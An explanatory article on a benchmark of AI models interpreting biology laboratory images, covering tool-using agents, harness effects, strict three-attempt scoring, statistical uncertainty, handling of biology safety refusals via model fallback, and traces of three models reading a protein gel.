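The confidence ratings were somewhat informative. The paper shows results for nine models, and seven of them gave enough low or moderate ratings to allow a comparison. Their high-confidence answers were about 6 to 20 percentage points more accurate than their other answers. A low rating is therefore a fairly good reason to distrust an answer, even though a high one is no reason to trust it. Gemini 3.7 Flash, one of the two most accurate models, and Mistral Medium 3.5, the least accurate of the ten, both gave high confidence to more than 96% of their answers, so their ratings don't help even in this way.

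A model's internal activity offers another signal besides what it writes about its confidence. Vo and colleagues trained small programs to predict failures from that activity before the model began to answer, and had some success at predicting whether the answer would be right. The method needs access to the model's internals, which a laboratory that pays for GPT or Gemini does not have.

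## Giving the models tools to inspect the image

In direct viewing, a model converts the picture into tokens once and does all its reasoning from those. ScienceOne AI, which trains models for scientific research, argues in *S1-VL* (2026) that this is a basic weakness for scientific images, because they are dense and the answer may depend on a small detail. An agent can return to the image file on every turn. It usually does so by writing a few lines of code, which let it:

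- Crop and enlarge part of the picture. This adds no detail to the file, but the model receives more tokens for the part that matters.
- Raise the contrast, so that a faint band stands out from the grey around it.
- Draw guide lines, for example from a band to the scale at the side of a gel, and then view the marked copy.
- Measure in pixels or degrees and convert the result. On a circular map of a 5,000 bp plasmid, a coloured segment that spans 50 degrees is 5,000 × 50/360, or about 694 bp long.
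- Count by program. The code separates bright pixels from dark ones, numbers each connected clump and discards the clumps that touch the edge. It will count two touching cells as one unless the agent notices.

After cropping an image or adding guide lines, the model still has to look at the result and judge it. When it measures or counts with code, it may hardly need to use its vision, because the code returns a number and the model only has to know which number answers the question. Tools can therefore raise a model's score without improving how well it sees the image.

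### The two set-ups

Lau and colleagues ran seven of their ten models as agents, leaving out Muse Spark 1.2, MiniMax-M3 and Mistral Medium 3.5. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated Linux environment that contained the image, Tesseract (a program that reads printed text) and common Python libraries for image analysis. The agent could view the original image or crops it had made, and had to write its answer to a file.

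The sandbox had no internet access, so an agent could not search for the paper an image came from or, now that VIALS is public, for the reference answer.

Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes a similar set-up. Each model receives the question and the locations of the image files, and works in an offline Python sandbox that also includes Tesseract. It gets three attempts at each question, with up to 100 turns per attempt. The benchmark uses 174 images. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna judges the answers, replacing GPT-5-mini.

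Artificial Analysis also runs every model in Stirrup, while Lau and colleagues used several harnesses. The launch results come largely from models at high or maximum effort, while Lau and colleagues kept each developer's default effort setting for direct viewing.

The third difference is that Artificial Analysis provides its image-viewing tool only to models that accept images. A text-only model can still take the test by running code on the files and reading the output. It could measure a band's position or count bright spots this way, and any points it earned would reflect its programming skill and knowledge of biology.

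### What the tools changed

The table shows mean accuracy. Codex is OpenAI's agent software, Claude Code is Anthropic's, and OpenCode is an open-source harness that can run models from many developers.

| Model | Harness | Direct viewing | With tools | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | OpenCode | 24.4% | 65.8% | +41.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Code | 24.4% | 64.2% | +39.8 |
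| Kimi K3 | OpenCode | 20.9% | 64.2% | +43.3 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | OpenCode | 26.5% | 60.7% | +34.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex | 26.5% | 49.1% | +22.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenCode | 26.5% | 40.4% | +13.9 |
| Grok 4.6 | OpenCode | 20.5% | 45.8% | +25.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | OpenCode | 21.5% | 35.2% | +13.7 |
| GLM-4.6V | OpenCode | 10.8% | 7.0% | −3.7 |

Four of the seven models more than doubled their scores, and Kimi K3 tripled its score, although the models themselves had not changed.

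The tools also widened the gaps between the top models and changed their order. Without tools, the six best of these models scored within 6 points of each other. In OpenCode, their scores were spread over more than 30 points. GPT-5.6 Sol fell from joint first to fifth, while Kimi K3 rose from fifth to second. A laboratory planning to use agents would have learned little from the direct-viewing ranking.

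GLM-4.6V fell from about 52 correct attempts out of 483 to about 34. Lau and colleagues do not explain the drop, but working as an agent adds ways to fail. The code has to run, and the answer has to be in the right file and format. A weaker model can lose points this way on questions it would have answered correctly by looking at the image.

### The same model in a different harness

GPT-5.6 Sol got about 42 more attempts right in Codex, its own developer's software, than in OpenCode. Claude Opus 5 did slightly better in OpenCode than in its developer's Claude Code, but the difference was only about 8 attempts out of 483 and may well be chance.

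Harnesses differ in the instructions they add, how they return images to the model and when they end a run. Lau and colleagues did not test which of these differences mattered. GPT-5.6 Sol used about 3.5 times as many tokens in Codex, so it may have done better there mainly because it worked longer.

Artificial Analysis runs every model in Stirrup, which avoids favouring any developer's software. Stirrup may still suit some models better than others, particularly if a developer has trained its model to work in a different harness. In the VIALS-AA launch results, Gemini 4 Carbon was only two questions ahead of GPT-6 Astra, and a harness effect much smaller than the nine points for GPT-5.6 Sol could reverse that order.

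### Does the gain come from perception?

Lau and colleagues conclude that the models have two separate shortcomings, a perception gap and an interpretation gap. Accuracy rises by up to 43 points when the models can crop, zoom and measure, so they must already have much of the necessary knowledge but be unable to apply it just by looking at the image. The interpretation gap remains even with tools. Lau and colleagues attribute the best agent's remaining failures mainly to misread scientific conventions and poor use of domain knowledge.

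The argument about knowledge is fairly strong. Claude Opus 5 could not have gained 41 points by looking up biology, because the sandbox was offline and its libraries were for mathematics and image processing. The argument is in some tension with the paper's own abstract, which attributes the models' poor performance partly to limits in domain knowledge.

It is less clear that the whole gain comes from perception. The agents could also work through many turns, check a result and change their answer, whereas in direct viewing they had to answer in a single response, so some of the improvement may come from extra reasoning. Kimi K3 used about five times as many tokens as GPT-5.6 Sol in direct viewing and still scored lower, which is some evidence that longer reasoning alone does little, but this compares two different models. A proper control would let the same model reason for longer without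 tools.

Code can also prevent slips in arithmetic, but these were probably too rare in direct viewing to explain much of the gain.

The interpretation gap is harder to defend because it is whatever shortfall the tools did not fix. GPT-5.6 Sol scored nearly nine points higher in Codex than in OpenCode with the same knowledge of biology, so at least that part of its shortfall in OpenCode had some other cause, such as poor use of the tools. Gemini 3.1 Pro was 3 points behind Claude Opus 5 in direct viewing but 31 points behind in OpenCode. Claude Opus 5 may know more biology, or it may be better at inspecting images.

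The remainder would also include overly narrow accepted ranges and mistakes in the reference answers. Lau and colleagues publish error categories only for direct viewing, so readers cannot check what went wrong in the agents' failed attempts.

They also do not give the agents' scores by domain, which would help test whether perception was the main obstacle. If it was, cell counting should have improved a great deal, because the models were worst at it and code can help them count.

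In another test, a biologist could crop and enlarge the relevant part of an image and show it to the model in a single call. If the model then answered correctly, it had been failing to find or make out the detail. If it failed on the enlarged image but succeeded with code, it needed measurement. If it failed both ways, missing knowledge would be a more likely cause.

So far, the results support the narrower claim that the more capable models often failed for reasons other than missing knowledge when they viewed images directly. Missing knowledge can explain at most the 34% of attempts that Claude Opus 5 still got wrong with tools.

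### Should a test allow tools?

Lau and colleagues prefer direct viewing partly because trained scientists can manage without tools, and partly because modern experiments are so large. In Cell Painting, for example, researchers stain cells with several fluorescent dyes and photograph how the cells respond to hundreds of thousands of chemical and genetic changes. Interpreting results is already a bottleneck in drug discovery, and a model that needs 10 to 432 times as many tokens to read each image will do less to relieve it.

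Another advantage of direct viewing is that it isolates an ability developers can try to improve. ScienceOne AI describes *Zooming without Zooming*, a project by Wei and colleagues that tries to train a model to get the benefit of close inspection without cropping the image. A test in which every model can crop would be a poor way to find out whether this training had worked.

The claim that scientists do not need tools is less convincing. The reference answer to the Nrf2 question depends on densitometry. Microbiologists measure zones of inhibition with rulers or calipers, and researchers normally analyse Cell Painting images with software instead of by eye. A model that answers such questions with a measuring program works much as a scientist would.

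The cost argument also depends on how a laboratory uses the agent. In both tests, the agent starts from scratch on every question. But in an experiment with thousands of similar images, it could write a counting program once, check it on a few images and run it on the rest at very little extra cost.

Artificial Analysis's approach is closer to how a laboratory would probably use these models. A biologist with a photograph of a gel wants the right answer and has little reason to care whether the model enlarged the picture first. Developers also increasingly build models to inspect images this way. According to ScienceOne AI, OpenAI's o3, released in 2025, was among the first to manipulate images as part of its reasoning.

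Because of this realism, the VIALS-AA score combines visual perception, programming and persistence. If a new model scores higher, readers cannot tell from the score alone which of these improved.

An agent test is the better guide for choosing a model to use, but direct viewing better shows whether a model's vision has improved. Tools make such a difference that Claude Opus 5's average with them in August was slightly above Gemini 4 Carbon's winning score in November, although the August measure was more lenient.

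### When a safety filter blocks the question

Neither method works if a developer's safeguards block the questions. Anthropic's safeguards blocked most of them when Lau and colleagues tried Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* lists drug design, molecular design, virology and toxicology among the subjects affected, and advises against using the model for professional biology research. Several VIALS domains overlap with these subjects, although reading a gel or plasmid map is usually harmless.

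The blocks come from classifiers, which Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes as smaller AI systems that detect restricted biology requests and harmful outputs. Anthropic accepts some disruption to legitimate work because it thinks misuse of Fable 5 in biology could be catastrophic. It considers Claude Opus 5 less dangerous in this area. DeepLearning.AI's article *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that biology questions therefore do not trigger the same response on Opus 5. Lau and colleagues got an answer from Opus 5 on all 483 direct attempts.

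An evaluator can leave a heavily blocked model out, as Lau and colleagues did, or count each refusal as a wrong answer. *Fallbacks*, a guide to evaluation software from Britain's AI Security Institute, warns that a refusal scored as zero looks the same as a genuine failure. If VIALS-AA counted refusals as wrong answers, a single refusal would fail the whole question under its pass^3 rule.

The remaining option is a fallback, in which another model answers the blocked request. How blocked requests are handled can change a score greatly. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, also from DeepLearning.AI, reports two scores for Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. The testing company Vals AI recorded 93.18% (second place) when Claude Opus 4.8 answered the blocked questions. The score was 55.56% (94th place) when refusals counted as failures.

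#### What "with fallback" means in VIALS-AA

Artificial Analysis marks its launch entries for Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 "with fallback". Its model page, *Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)*, identifies the setting as "Default Fallback". According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, this setting sends a blocked request to another Claude model, chosen according to the reason for the block. Some categories of request have no recommended replacement model, so a request in one of them stays refused.

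Each turn of an agent's run is a separate request, so the model can change partway through. Suppose a classifier blocks Opus 5.5 on turn 4 of a 20-turn run. Another model takes that turn, and Anthropic's system normally sends later turns straight to the same replacement, which it calls sticky routing. The replacement could therefore complete 17 of the 20 turns and submit the answer, which would be credited to Opus 5.5. The replacement would have the earlier messages and tool results, but probably not Opus 5.5's internal reasoning, which most other Claude models cannot read.

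Fallback has been fairly uncommon on broader tests. When Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Claude Fable 5.1 on its Intelligence Index, other models produced about 4% of the output tokens. Artificial Analysis (2026) had earlier found that Fable 5 fell back to another model on 9% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam.

The share could be much higher on VIALS-AA, because all of its questions concern the life sciences. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, the model has the same expanded biology safeguards as Fable 5. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* says that most requests to Opus 5.5 do not trigger a fallback, but that includes requests of every kind, most of which presumably have nothing to do with biology.

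By contrast, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5.5* (2026) describes new safeguards for cybersecurity, while the model's biology safeguards carry over from an earlier Sonnet. The two Claude entries may therefore contain very different amounts of another model's work despite having the same label.

Fallback might not lower the score much. When Anthropic's apps block a biology request to Fable 5, they send it to Opus 5, the most accurate agent in Lau and colleagues' test. Anthropic does not publish the routing for each model, but if Opus 5 also replaces Opus 5.5, the score might hardly change, even though it would be a poor measure of Opus 5.5.

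A score "with fallback" is best understood as a score for Anthropic's service with a particular setting turned on. It is useful to a laboratory that uses the same setting, which customers of Anthropic's programming interface must turn on themselves. A laboratory that leaves it off may get refusals where Artificial Analysis got answers. To compare the models themselves, readers would need to know how many attempts used a replacement model. Evaluators can record this because Anthropic's system identifies the model that produced each response.

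The amount of fallback may also change without a new model release, because Anthropic continues to adjust its safeguards. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) follows how models respond to a fixed set of 542 biology prompts, some hazardous and some benign. In early November, as Artificial Analysis was preparing its launch, the share of benign prompts that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to 57%. If Opus 5.5's safeguards changed in a similar way, tests in October and November could measure different mixtures of models under the same name.

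## Scoring three attempts, and the November 2026 results

Each model answers 161 questions three times, producing 483 graded answers. There are several ways to turn those answers into a percentage, and they can give the same model scores that differ by tens of points. Artificial Analysis chose a strict method for VIALS-AA, which affects both the scores and the gaps between them.

### Three ways to count

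The reference answer to the question about M2-like macrophages is 989. Suppose a model submits 989, 989 and 990. If the experts set no accepted range, two of its three attempts are correct. Mean accuracy gives the model two-thirds of a point. Pass@3 gives it the full point because at least one attempt was right, while pass^3 gives it nothing because one was wrong.

In general, let N be the number of questions and c the number of correct attempts at a question, from 0 to 3. Then:

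- Mean accuracy = (the sum of c over all questions) / 3N
- pass@3 = (the number of questions with c of at least 1) / N
- pass^3 = (the number of questions with c equal to 3) / N

Mean accuracy always lies between the other two scores. All three scores are equal only if the model gets each question right on every attempt or wrong on every attempt.

We can treat each question as having some chance, p, that the model answers it correctly on any one attempt. If the attempts are independent, the chance of three correct answers is p³. The chance of three wrong answers is (1 − p)³, so the chance of at least one correct answer is 1 − (1 − p)³. A model's expected pass^3 is the average of p³ over all the questions, and its expected pass@3 is the average of 1 − (1 − p)³.

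A model with a 50% chance of answering each question correctly on any attempt would have an expected mean accuracy of 50%, a pass@3 of 87.5% and a pass^3 of 12.5%. On VIALS, it would solve about 141 questions at least once in three attempts, but only about 20 all three times.

Imagine a second model that always gets the same half of the questions right and the other half wrong. It scores 50% on all three measures. The two models have the same mean accuracy, but a biologist would much prefer the second, at least after learning which questions it can handle.

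Because pass^3 cubes the chance of success, it punishes even a fairly low error rate:

| Chance of success per attempt | At least one of three right | All three right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 87.5% | 12.5% |
| 80% | 99.2% | 51.2% |
| 90% | 99.9% | 72.9% |
| 95% | over 99.9% | 85.7% |
| 99% | over 99.9% | 97.0% |

### Why require all three?

Artificial Analysis requires three correct answers because a result that changes between runs "cannot be relied on in scientific work". Lau and colleagues make the same argument and call three out of three a basic requirement for trusting a model in critical research, but they use mean accuracy for their own main results.

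This choice is unusual even for Artificial Analysis. The company also runs each task three times in Terminal-Bench 4.0 and Terminal-Bench-Science, two tests of work done through a computer's command line, but it scores both by pass@1, which here amounts to mean accuracy. A model could therefore be as good at VIALS-AA as at one of those tests and still score much lower on VIALS-AA.

Reliability matters, because a laboratory that gets two different molecular weights from the same gel has a problem even if one of them is right. But the strict rule discards information that a laboratory might want.

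Gemini 4 Carbon failed 58 questions under this rule. It may have answered all of them correctly in two of the three attempts, or in none, so its mean accuracy could be anywhere from 64% to 88%. A biologist who plans to ask each question once should care most about this missing figure, because it is the chance that a single answer is correct.

A laboratory can also reduce inconsistency by running the model three times and taking the majority answer, which is correct whenever at least two of the attempts are. If all three answers differ, a person can look at the image. This triples the cost of running the model, but that may be reasonable for an important measurement. pass^3 gives a model no credit for a question if any attempt is wrong, even when this check would catch the error.

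Three correct answers also don't prove that a model is reliable on a question. A model with a 37% chance of success per attempt would still get three in a row about 5% of the time. pass^3 is more useful as an average over many questions than as proof of reliability on any one of them.

The rule also makes the score more sensitive to grading mistakes. A model gets no credit for a question if the judge wrongly rejects one of three correct answers, but wrongly accepting one answer usually doesn't help the model, because it still needs the other two. Grading mistakes will therefore tend to lower pass^3, though probably not by much if the judge is as accurate as the one Lau and colleagues tested.

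### The launch scores

The table gives six of the scores that Artificial Analysis published on 6 November. The counts for the first two models come from the launch article, and the others are calculated from the rounded percentages.

| Model and setting | pass^3 | Questions right three times |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 64% | 103 |
| GPT-6 Astra (max) | 63% | 101 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max, with fallback) | 61% | 98 or 99 |
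| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (max, with fallback) | 60% | 96 or 97 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol (max) | 59% | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (max) | 45% | 72 or 73 |

The top five models, from three developers, scored within eight questions of one another. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored at least 22 questions below the lowest of them. The two Claude scores may include answers from other models because of the fallback setting.

In the table, Google ranks first, OpenAI second and Anthropic third. The large gap below GPT-6.1 Sol probably reflects a real difference, but the order of the five models above the gap is much less certain.

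### Kimi and Astra solve similar numbers of questions

Artificial Analysis found that Kimi K3.1 Pro and GPT-6 Astra each solved around three-quarters of the questions, or about 121, at least once. Astra got 101 right all three times, so it was inconsistent on about 20. Kimi was inconsistent on about 48, which is why it looks much weaker in the table.

These figures also give a rough idea of how often each model succeeds on a single attempt, if we assume that:

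- every question is either solvable or impossible for a given model
- the model has the same chance of success on each question it can solve

Under this assumption, dividing pass^3 by pass@3 gives roughly the chance of getting a solvable question right three times in a row. For Kimi, this is 45/75, or 0.60. The cube root of 0.60 is about 0.84, so Kimi would succeed on about 84% of attempts at questions it can solve. For Astra, the ratio is 63/75, or 0.84, and its cube root gives a success rate of about 94%.

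The calculation uses pass@3 as the share of solvable questions. This is nearly accurate here, because a model with an 84% success rate would fail all three attempts on only about 1 in 250 solvable questions. The rounding in "around three-quarters" matters a little more. If the true figure were between 72% and 78% for both models, Kimi's success rate would be between 83% and 86%, and Astra's between 93% and 96%.

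So an 18-point difference in pass^3 may come from a difference of about 10 points per attempt on the solvable questions. The gap in mean accuracy over all 161 questions would be smaller still, with about 63% for Kimi and 71% for Astra. Someone who used both models and asked each question once would probably notice a difference, but a smaller one than the leaderboard shows. However, Kimi would be wrong nearly three times as often as Astra on questions that both can solve, which is a serious drawback if nobody checks the answers.

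#### What if the questions are not equally hard?

The solvable questions are almost certainly not equally easy. Without tools, GPT-5.6 Sol was nearly three times as accurate on phylogenetic trees as on cell counting. Tools may have narrowed such gaps, but are unlikely to have eliminated them.

The published figures fit other explanations just as well. Suppose instead that each model always gets some questions right, always gets some wrong, and has an even chance on the rest. The following shares would produce the same pass@3 and pass^3 scores:

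| Type of question | Kimi K3.1 Pro | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 40% | 61% |
| Right half the time | 40% | 16% |
| Always wrong | 20% | 23% |

In this version, Kimi gets 40% of the questions right every time and another 40% right half the time, rather than making occasional errors on all the questions it can do.

The difference matters to a laboratory considering running Kimi three times and taking the majority answer. If the solvable questions are equally hard, voting would raise Kimi to about 70% and Astra to about 74%, cutting Astra's lead from 9 points to about 4. If Kimi is tossing coins, voting does not help, because the majority of three tosses is right no more often than a single toss. Kimi would stay at 60% and Astra at 69%.

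Artificial Analysis could show which explanation is closer to the truth by publishing how many questions each model got right exactly once or twice. If the questions are equally difficult, Kimi should have about 40 questions with two correct answers and about 8 with one. Under the coin-toss explanation, it should have about 24 of each.

Even without these counts or any assumption about difficulty, mean accuracy can be narrowed to a range, because each question a model answers inconsistently adds either one-third or two-thirds of a point. Kimi's mean accuracy must be between about 55% and 65%, and Astra's between about 67% and 71%, so Astra is ahead on this measure too, by at least about two percentage points.

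### Is Gemini 4 Carbon really first?

The model that got the most questions right may not be the best of these models at reading laboratory images, because another 161 questions of the same kind would have produced somewhat different scores.

The usual estimate of this uncertainty starts with the standard error, a measure of how much a percentage varies by chance:

standard error = √(score × (1 − score) / number of questions)

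For Gemini 4 Carbon, the standard error is √(0.64 × 0.36 / 161), or about 3.8 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of error of about 7 points either way. The score is therefore compatible with a true success rate between about 57% and 71%, and the other four models near the top scored well within that range.

The formula uses the number of questions, 161, rather than the number of attempts, 483, because three attempts at one question are little evidence of how the model would do on another, and pass^3 combines them into a single pass or fail anyway. Handshake AI would need about four times as many questions to halve the margin of error. Lau and colleagues say they are privately developing hundreds more, to refresh the benchmark and keep models from being tuned to the public questions.

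The margin is approximate because it treats the questions as a random sample, whereas experts wrote them to meet targets for each domain. It also doesn't account for problems that adding questions wouldn't fix, such as a harness that suits one model better than another.

Running the same questions again could also change the order. GPT-6 Astra's count on a second run would usually land within about 8 of 101 under the equal-difficulty assumption, or within about 3 under the coin-toss assumption. Either variation could overturn a two-question lead, even if Gemini's score stayed the same.

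#### Comparing models question by question

Comparing two models' margins of error is a rather crude way to decide which is better, because both models answered the same 161 questions. If the set happens to contain many blurry gels, it is probably harder for both, and that shared difficulty should not count as uncertainty about the difference between them.

A paired comparison deals with this by counting only the questions that one model passed and the other failed. If the two models are equally good, each of these questions is as likely to favour one as the other. The test, known as the sign test or the exact version of McNemar's test, calculates how often a fair coin would give a split at least as uneven as the one observed.

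Gemini's two-question lead over Astra cannot pass this test. The evidence for Gemini would be strongest if the models differed on only two questions and Gemini passed both. Even then, equal models would produce a split that uneven 50% of the time, just as two coins land the same way up half the time. The lead is weaker evidence if the models differed on more questions. For example, if Gemini alone passed 12 questions and Astra alone passed 10, a gap of two or more would occur by chance about 83% of the time.

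For Gemini's lead of eight questions over GPT-6.1 Sol, the answer depends on how often they differed. These are some of the ways in which such a lead could arise:

| Only Gemini passed | Only GPT-6.1 Sol passed | Chance of a gap this large between equal models |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 0.8% |
| 9 | 1 | 2.1% |
| 14 | 6 | 11.5% |
| 20 | 12 | 21.5% |

The first two rows would be good evidence that Gemini is better, but the last two would not. Treating the scores as coming from separate sets of questions would give the difference between the models a margin of error of nearly 11 points, so the 5-point gap would not be good evidence in any row.

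The lower rows seem more likely. GPT-6 Astra by itself was inconsistent on about 20 questions, and two models that are each inconsistent on that many will probably differ on a fair number of them. But readers can't check this from the total scores alone. The test requires a list of which questions each model passed, which Artificial Analysis could easily release.

When several models are about equally good, the one that scores highest has often had the best luck in that run, so its score is more likely to fall than to rise if somebody repeats the test.

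The scores are good evidence that the top five models are close to one another and that Kimi K3.1 Pro, at its tested setting, is less reliable than GPT-6 Astra. The gap between those two models is 28 or 29 questions, large enough that the second conclusion holds in a paired test however their successes overlap. For a laboratory choosing among the top five, cost and availability are probably better reasons to pick a model than a difference of a few questions.

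### Leading in three of eight domains

Artificial Analysis also reports that Gemini 4 Carbon leads in three of the eight domains, but this is quite weak as separate evidence for its first place.

Even in the largest domains, which have 23 questions each, a score of 64% has a margin of error of about 20 points either way. In the "other" domain, which has seven questions, the margin is about 36 points. A single error, such as a misread band or a missed cell, can easily change which model leads a domain.

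It also isn't surprising that a model leads in three domains. If five models were equally good at everything and chance alone decided which came first in each domain, without ties, at least one of them would lead in three or more of the eight domains about 84% of the time. A model that leads in only three domains was also matched or beaten by another model in each of the other five.

We can learn little from the August scores in the smallest domain, "other". Seven of the ten models that Lau and colleagues tested without tools scored 14.3% there, or 3 correct attempts out of 21. A model would get the same score by solving one question every time and failing the other six.

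A laboratory that mostly works with one kind of image still has good reason to look at the domain scores, since the differences between domains were large in August. It should treat a lead of one or two questions as a tie and try the leading models on its own images. Fifty gels with known answers would be a better guide than the 23 questions in the blotting domain.

### Comparing November with August

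Claude Opus 5's 65.8% with tools in August is mean accuracy and Gemini 4 Carbon's 64% in November is pass^3, so the lower November figure doesn't mean that models made no progress.

The wording of the August paper makes this mistake more likely. Lau and colleagues write in their conclusion that the best agent "solves only 65% of tasks". That agent, Claude Opus 5, got about 318 of its 483 attempts right, or 65.8%. It would have solved 65.8% of the questions, as Artificial Analysis uses the word, only if its attempts at each question had been all correct or all wrong.

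Claude Opus 5's real pass^3 was probably a good deal lower. If all solvable questions are equally difficult, pass^3 equals mean accuracy multiplied by the square of the success rate on those questions. On that assumption, Claude Opus 5's pass^3 would have been about 46% if the model was as consistent as Kimi K3.1 Pro, and about 58% if it was as consistent as GPT-6 Astra. Both estimates are below all of the top five scores in November, though 58% is only just below GPT-6.1 Sol's 59%.

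Lau and colleagues report that every model scored under 17% on pass^3 with direct viewing. The best pass@3 in that setting was around 40%, or about 64 questions. The leading agents in November therefore answered far more questions correctly on all three attempts than any August model without tools answered correctly even once.

The rise from under 17% to 64% is a fairer comparison than the apparent fall from 65.8%, because its two figures use the same measure and the same questions. But the rise combines the effects of tools, newer models and the other changes in set-up.

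The estimates for Claude Opus 5 suggest that tools account for most of the rise. If an August model could already reach between 46% and 58% with tools, newer models and other changes added perhaps 6 to 18 points. This is a rough guess because it uses one model's consistency to estimate another's. Artificial Analysis could measure the effect directly by running Claude Opus 5 through VIALS-AA, or by giving Gemini 4 Carbon the same questions without tools.

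### Models released after the launch

The launch scores do not include GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 Neon or Claude Fable 5.2. Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, three days after Artificial Analysis published the scores.

Claude Fable 5.2 leads the Intelligence Index with 65 points, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra second and Gemini 4 Neon third. Tests with images are a better basis than this index for guessing how these models would do on VIALS-AA.

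One such test is MMMU-Pro, which asks questions about images from 30 academic disciplines. Artificial Analysis' *MMMU-Pro Benchmark* gives GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon 89% each. The newer model therefore ties the winner of VIALS-AA on this test, but such close scores near the top of a test don't help much in predicting how models will rank on a harder one.

The Multimodal Knowledge Agent evaluation, a Google DeepMind benchmark, is closer to VIALS-AA because it tests agents on visually dense files such as engineering drawings and clinical scans. On its main measure, Artificial Analysis recorded 57% for Claude Fable 5.2, 56% for Gemini 4 Neon and 54% for Gemini 4 Carbon. Gains of this size on VIALS-AA would amount to three to five questions, enough to change the winner but too few to show that the new winner was better.

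The effort setting makes predictions even harder. On GDP.pdf, the test of reasoning over long documents, Gemini 4 Neon scored 33.4% at "high" and 28.0% at "xhigh", a setting meant to increase its effort. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 28.4%. Depending on the setting, Neon scored 5 points higher than Carbon or about the same.

The main difficulty in testing Claude Fable 5.2 would be its safeguards. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports improvements in vision but also describes strong biology safeguards on Fable, so other models might supply some of its answers, as with Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic offers the same underlying model, as Claude Mythos 5.2, to approved organisations, including ones in biomedical research. Running VIALS-AA on Mythos might therefore show more clearly how well the model itself reads laboratory images, while running it on Fable would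 show what most customers can expect.

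## Reading the traces: one gel, three models

Artificial Analysis published traces of three models answering the same question about a protein gel. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 answered correctly. Grok 4.7 inspected the image more than either of them but got the answer wrong. The right and wrong answers are only a few pixels apart, so a reader has a good chance of seeing in the traces where a model misread the image.

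### The gel

The task is to find protein spot 22 and use the vertical axis to give a range for its molecular weight. The reference answer is 40–50 kilodaltons (kDa).

Spots are typical of a two-dimensional gel, a type that Lau and colleagues include in the blotting domain. An ordinary protein gel sorts proteins by size alone, so one band may contain many proteins that happen to be about equally large. A two-dimensional gel also separates them by electric charge:

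1. The biologist puts the sample on a thin strip whose acidity changes steadily from one end to the other. A protein's charge depends on the acidity around it. In an electric field, each protein moves along the strip until it reaches the point where its positive and negative charges cancel out.
2. The biologist treats the strip with a detergent and lays it along the top of a slab of gel. The detergent unfolds the proteins and coats them with negative charge, roughly in proportion to their length.
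3. A second electric field pulls the proteins down through the slab, which sorts them by size as in an ordinary gel.

Each protein ends up as a spot. Its horizontal position depends on its original charge, and its vertical position on its size. A gel can have hundreds of spots, so researchers number the ones they want to discuss. They usually print the number beside the spot to avoid covering it, and connect the two with an arrow. The number's position has no scientific meaning.

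A dalton is roughly the mass of a hydrogen atom, and a kilodalton (kDa) is 1,000 daltons. The amino acids that make up proteins weigh about 110 daltons on average, so a 50 kDa protein is a chain of roughly 450 of them.

To convert a vertical position into a weight, the biologist runs a ladder, a mixture of proteins with known weights, down one side of the same gel. A spot level with the ladder's 50 kDa band is a protein of about 50 kDa.

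This ruler has a logarithmic scale. Over the useful range of a gel, the distance a protein travels falls roughly linearly with the logarithm of its weight, so equal distances represent equal ratios of weight. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a 100 kDa band is at row 100 of the image and a 25 kDa band is at row 300. The correct reading at row 200, halfway between them, is 50 kDa, because the weight halves from 100 to 50 and again from 50 to 25. Assuming a linear scale would give 62.5 kDa.

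In general, for a spot at row y between two bands at rows y₁ and y₂, with weights M₁ and M₂:

log M = log M₁ + (log M₂ − log M₁) × (y − y₁) / (y₂ − y₁)

Image software counts rows from the top, so a higher row number means a lower position and a lighter protein.

The models' answers were 40–50 kDa and 50–70 kDa, which suggests that the axis has marks at 40, 50 and 70. If so, the choice between these answers depends only on whether the spot is above or below the 50 kDa mark.

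### What the three models did

All three models received the same 412-by-409-pixel image, which has about a seventieth as many pixels as a 12-megapixel phone photograph.

GPT-6 Astra, at its "max" setting, checked the picture's size, opened it, made a copy four times as wide and high, and viewed the copy in its first four turns. It wrote "40-50 kDa" in its fifth turn and finished in its sixth. It did not measure pixels, draw reference lines or adjust the contrast.

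Claude Sonnet 5.5, also at "max", took 18 turns. It viewed the whole gel at three times its original size, then enlarged the region around spot 22 sixfold. It measured the positions of the ladder bands, examined pixels near the arrow, drew reference lines and made a copy with higher contrast. In turn 16 it calculated the molecular weight at four points in the image, and in turn 17 it submitted 40–50 kDa.

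Grok 4.7, at "xhigh", took 27 turns and viewed images 20 times, compared with twice for Astra. Grok laid a coordinate grid over the region, drew lines at known molecular weights and labelled individual pixels. It also tried thresholding, which separates pixels darker than a cut-off from the rest.

In its last annotated picture, Grok circled the printed "22" in orange and the tip of the arrow in red. The tip was on the green line Grok had drawn at 50 kDa. Grok then answered 50–70 kDa, citing the number and its leader, the line connecting it to the spot. Artificial Analysis suggests that Grok based its range on this annotation rather than the faint protein spot.

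### Redoing the calculation

Sonnet's calculation outputs rows and weights, so a reader can check the explanation with a pocket calculator. Sonnet calculated each weight in two ways, by joining the ladder bands with straight lines on a logarithmic scale and by fitting a smooth curve through them.

| Point in the image | Row | Weight, straight lines | Weight, smooth curve | Position relative to the 50 kDa line |
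|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre of the printed "22" | 159.0 | 53.0 kDa | 52.7 kDa | About 9 rows above |
| Tip of the arrow | 168.5 | 49.7 kDa | 49.7 kDa | About 1 row below |
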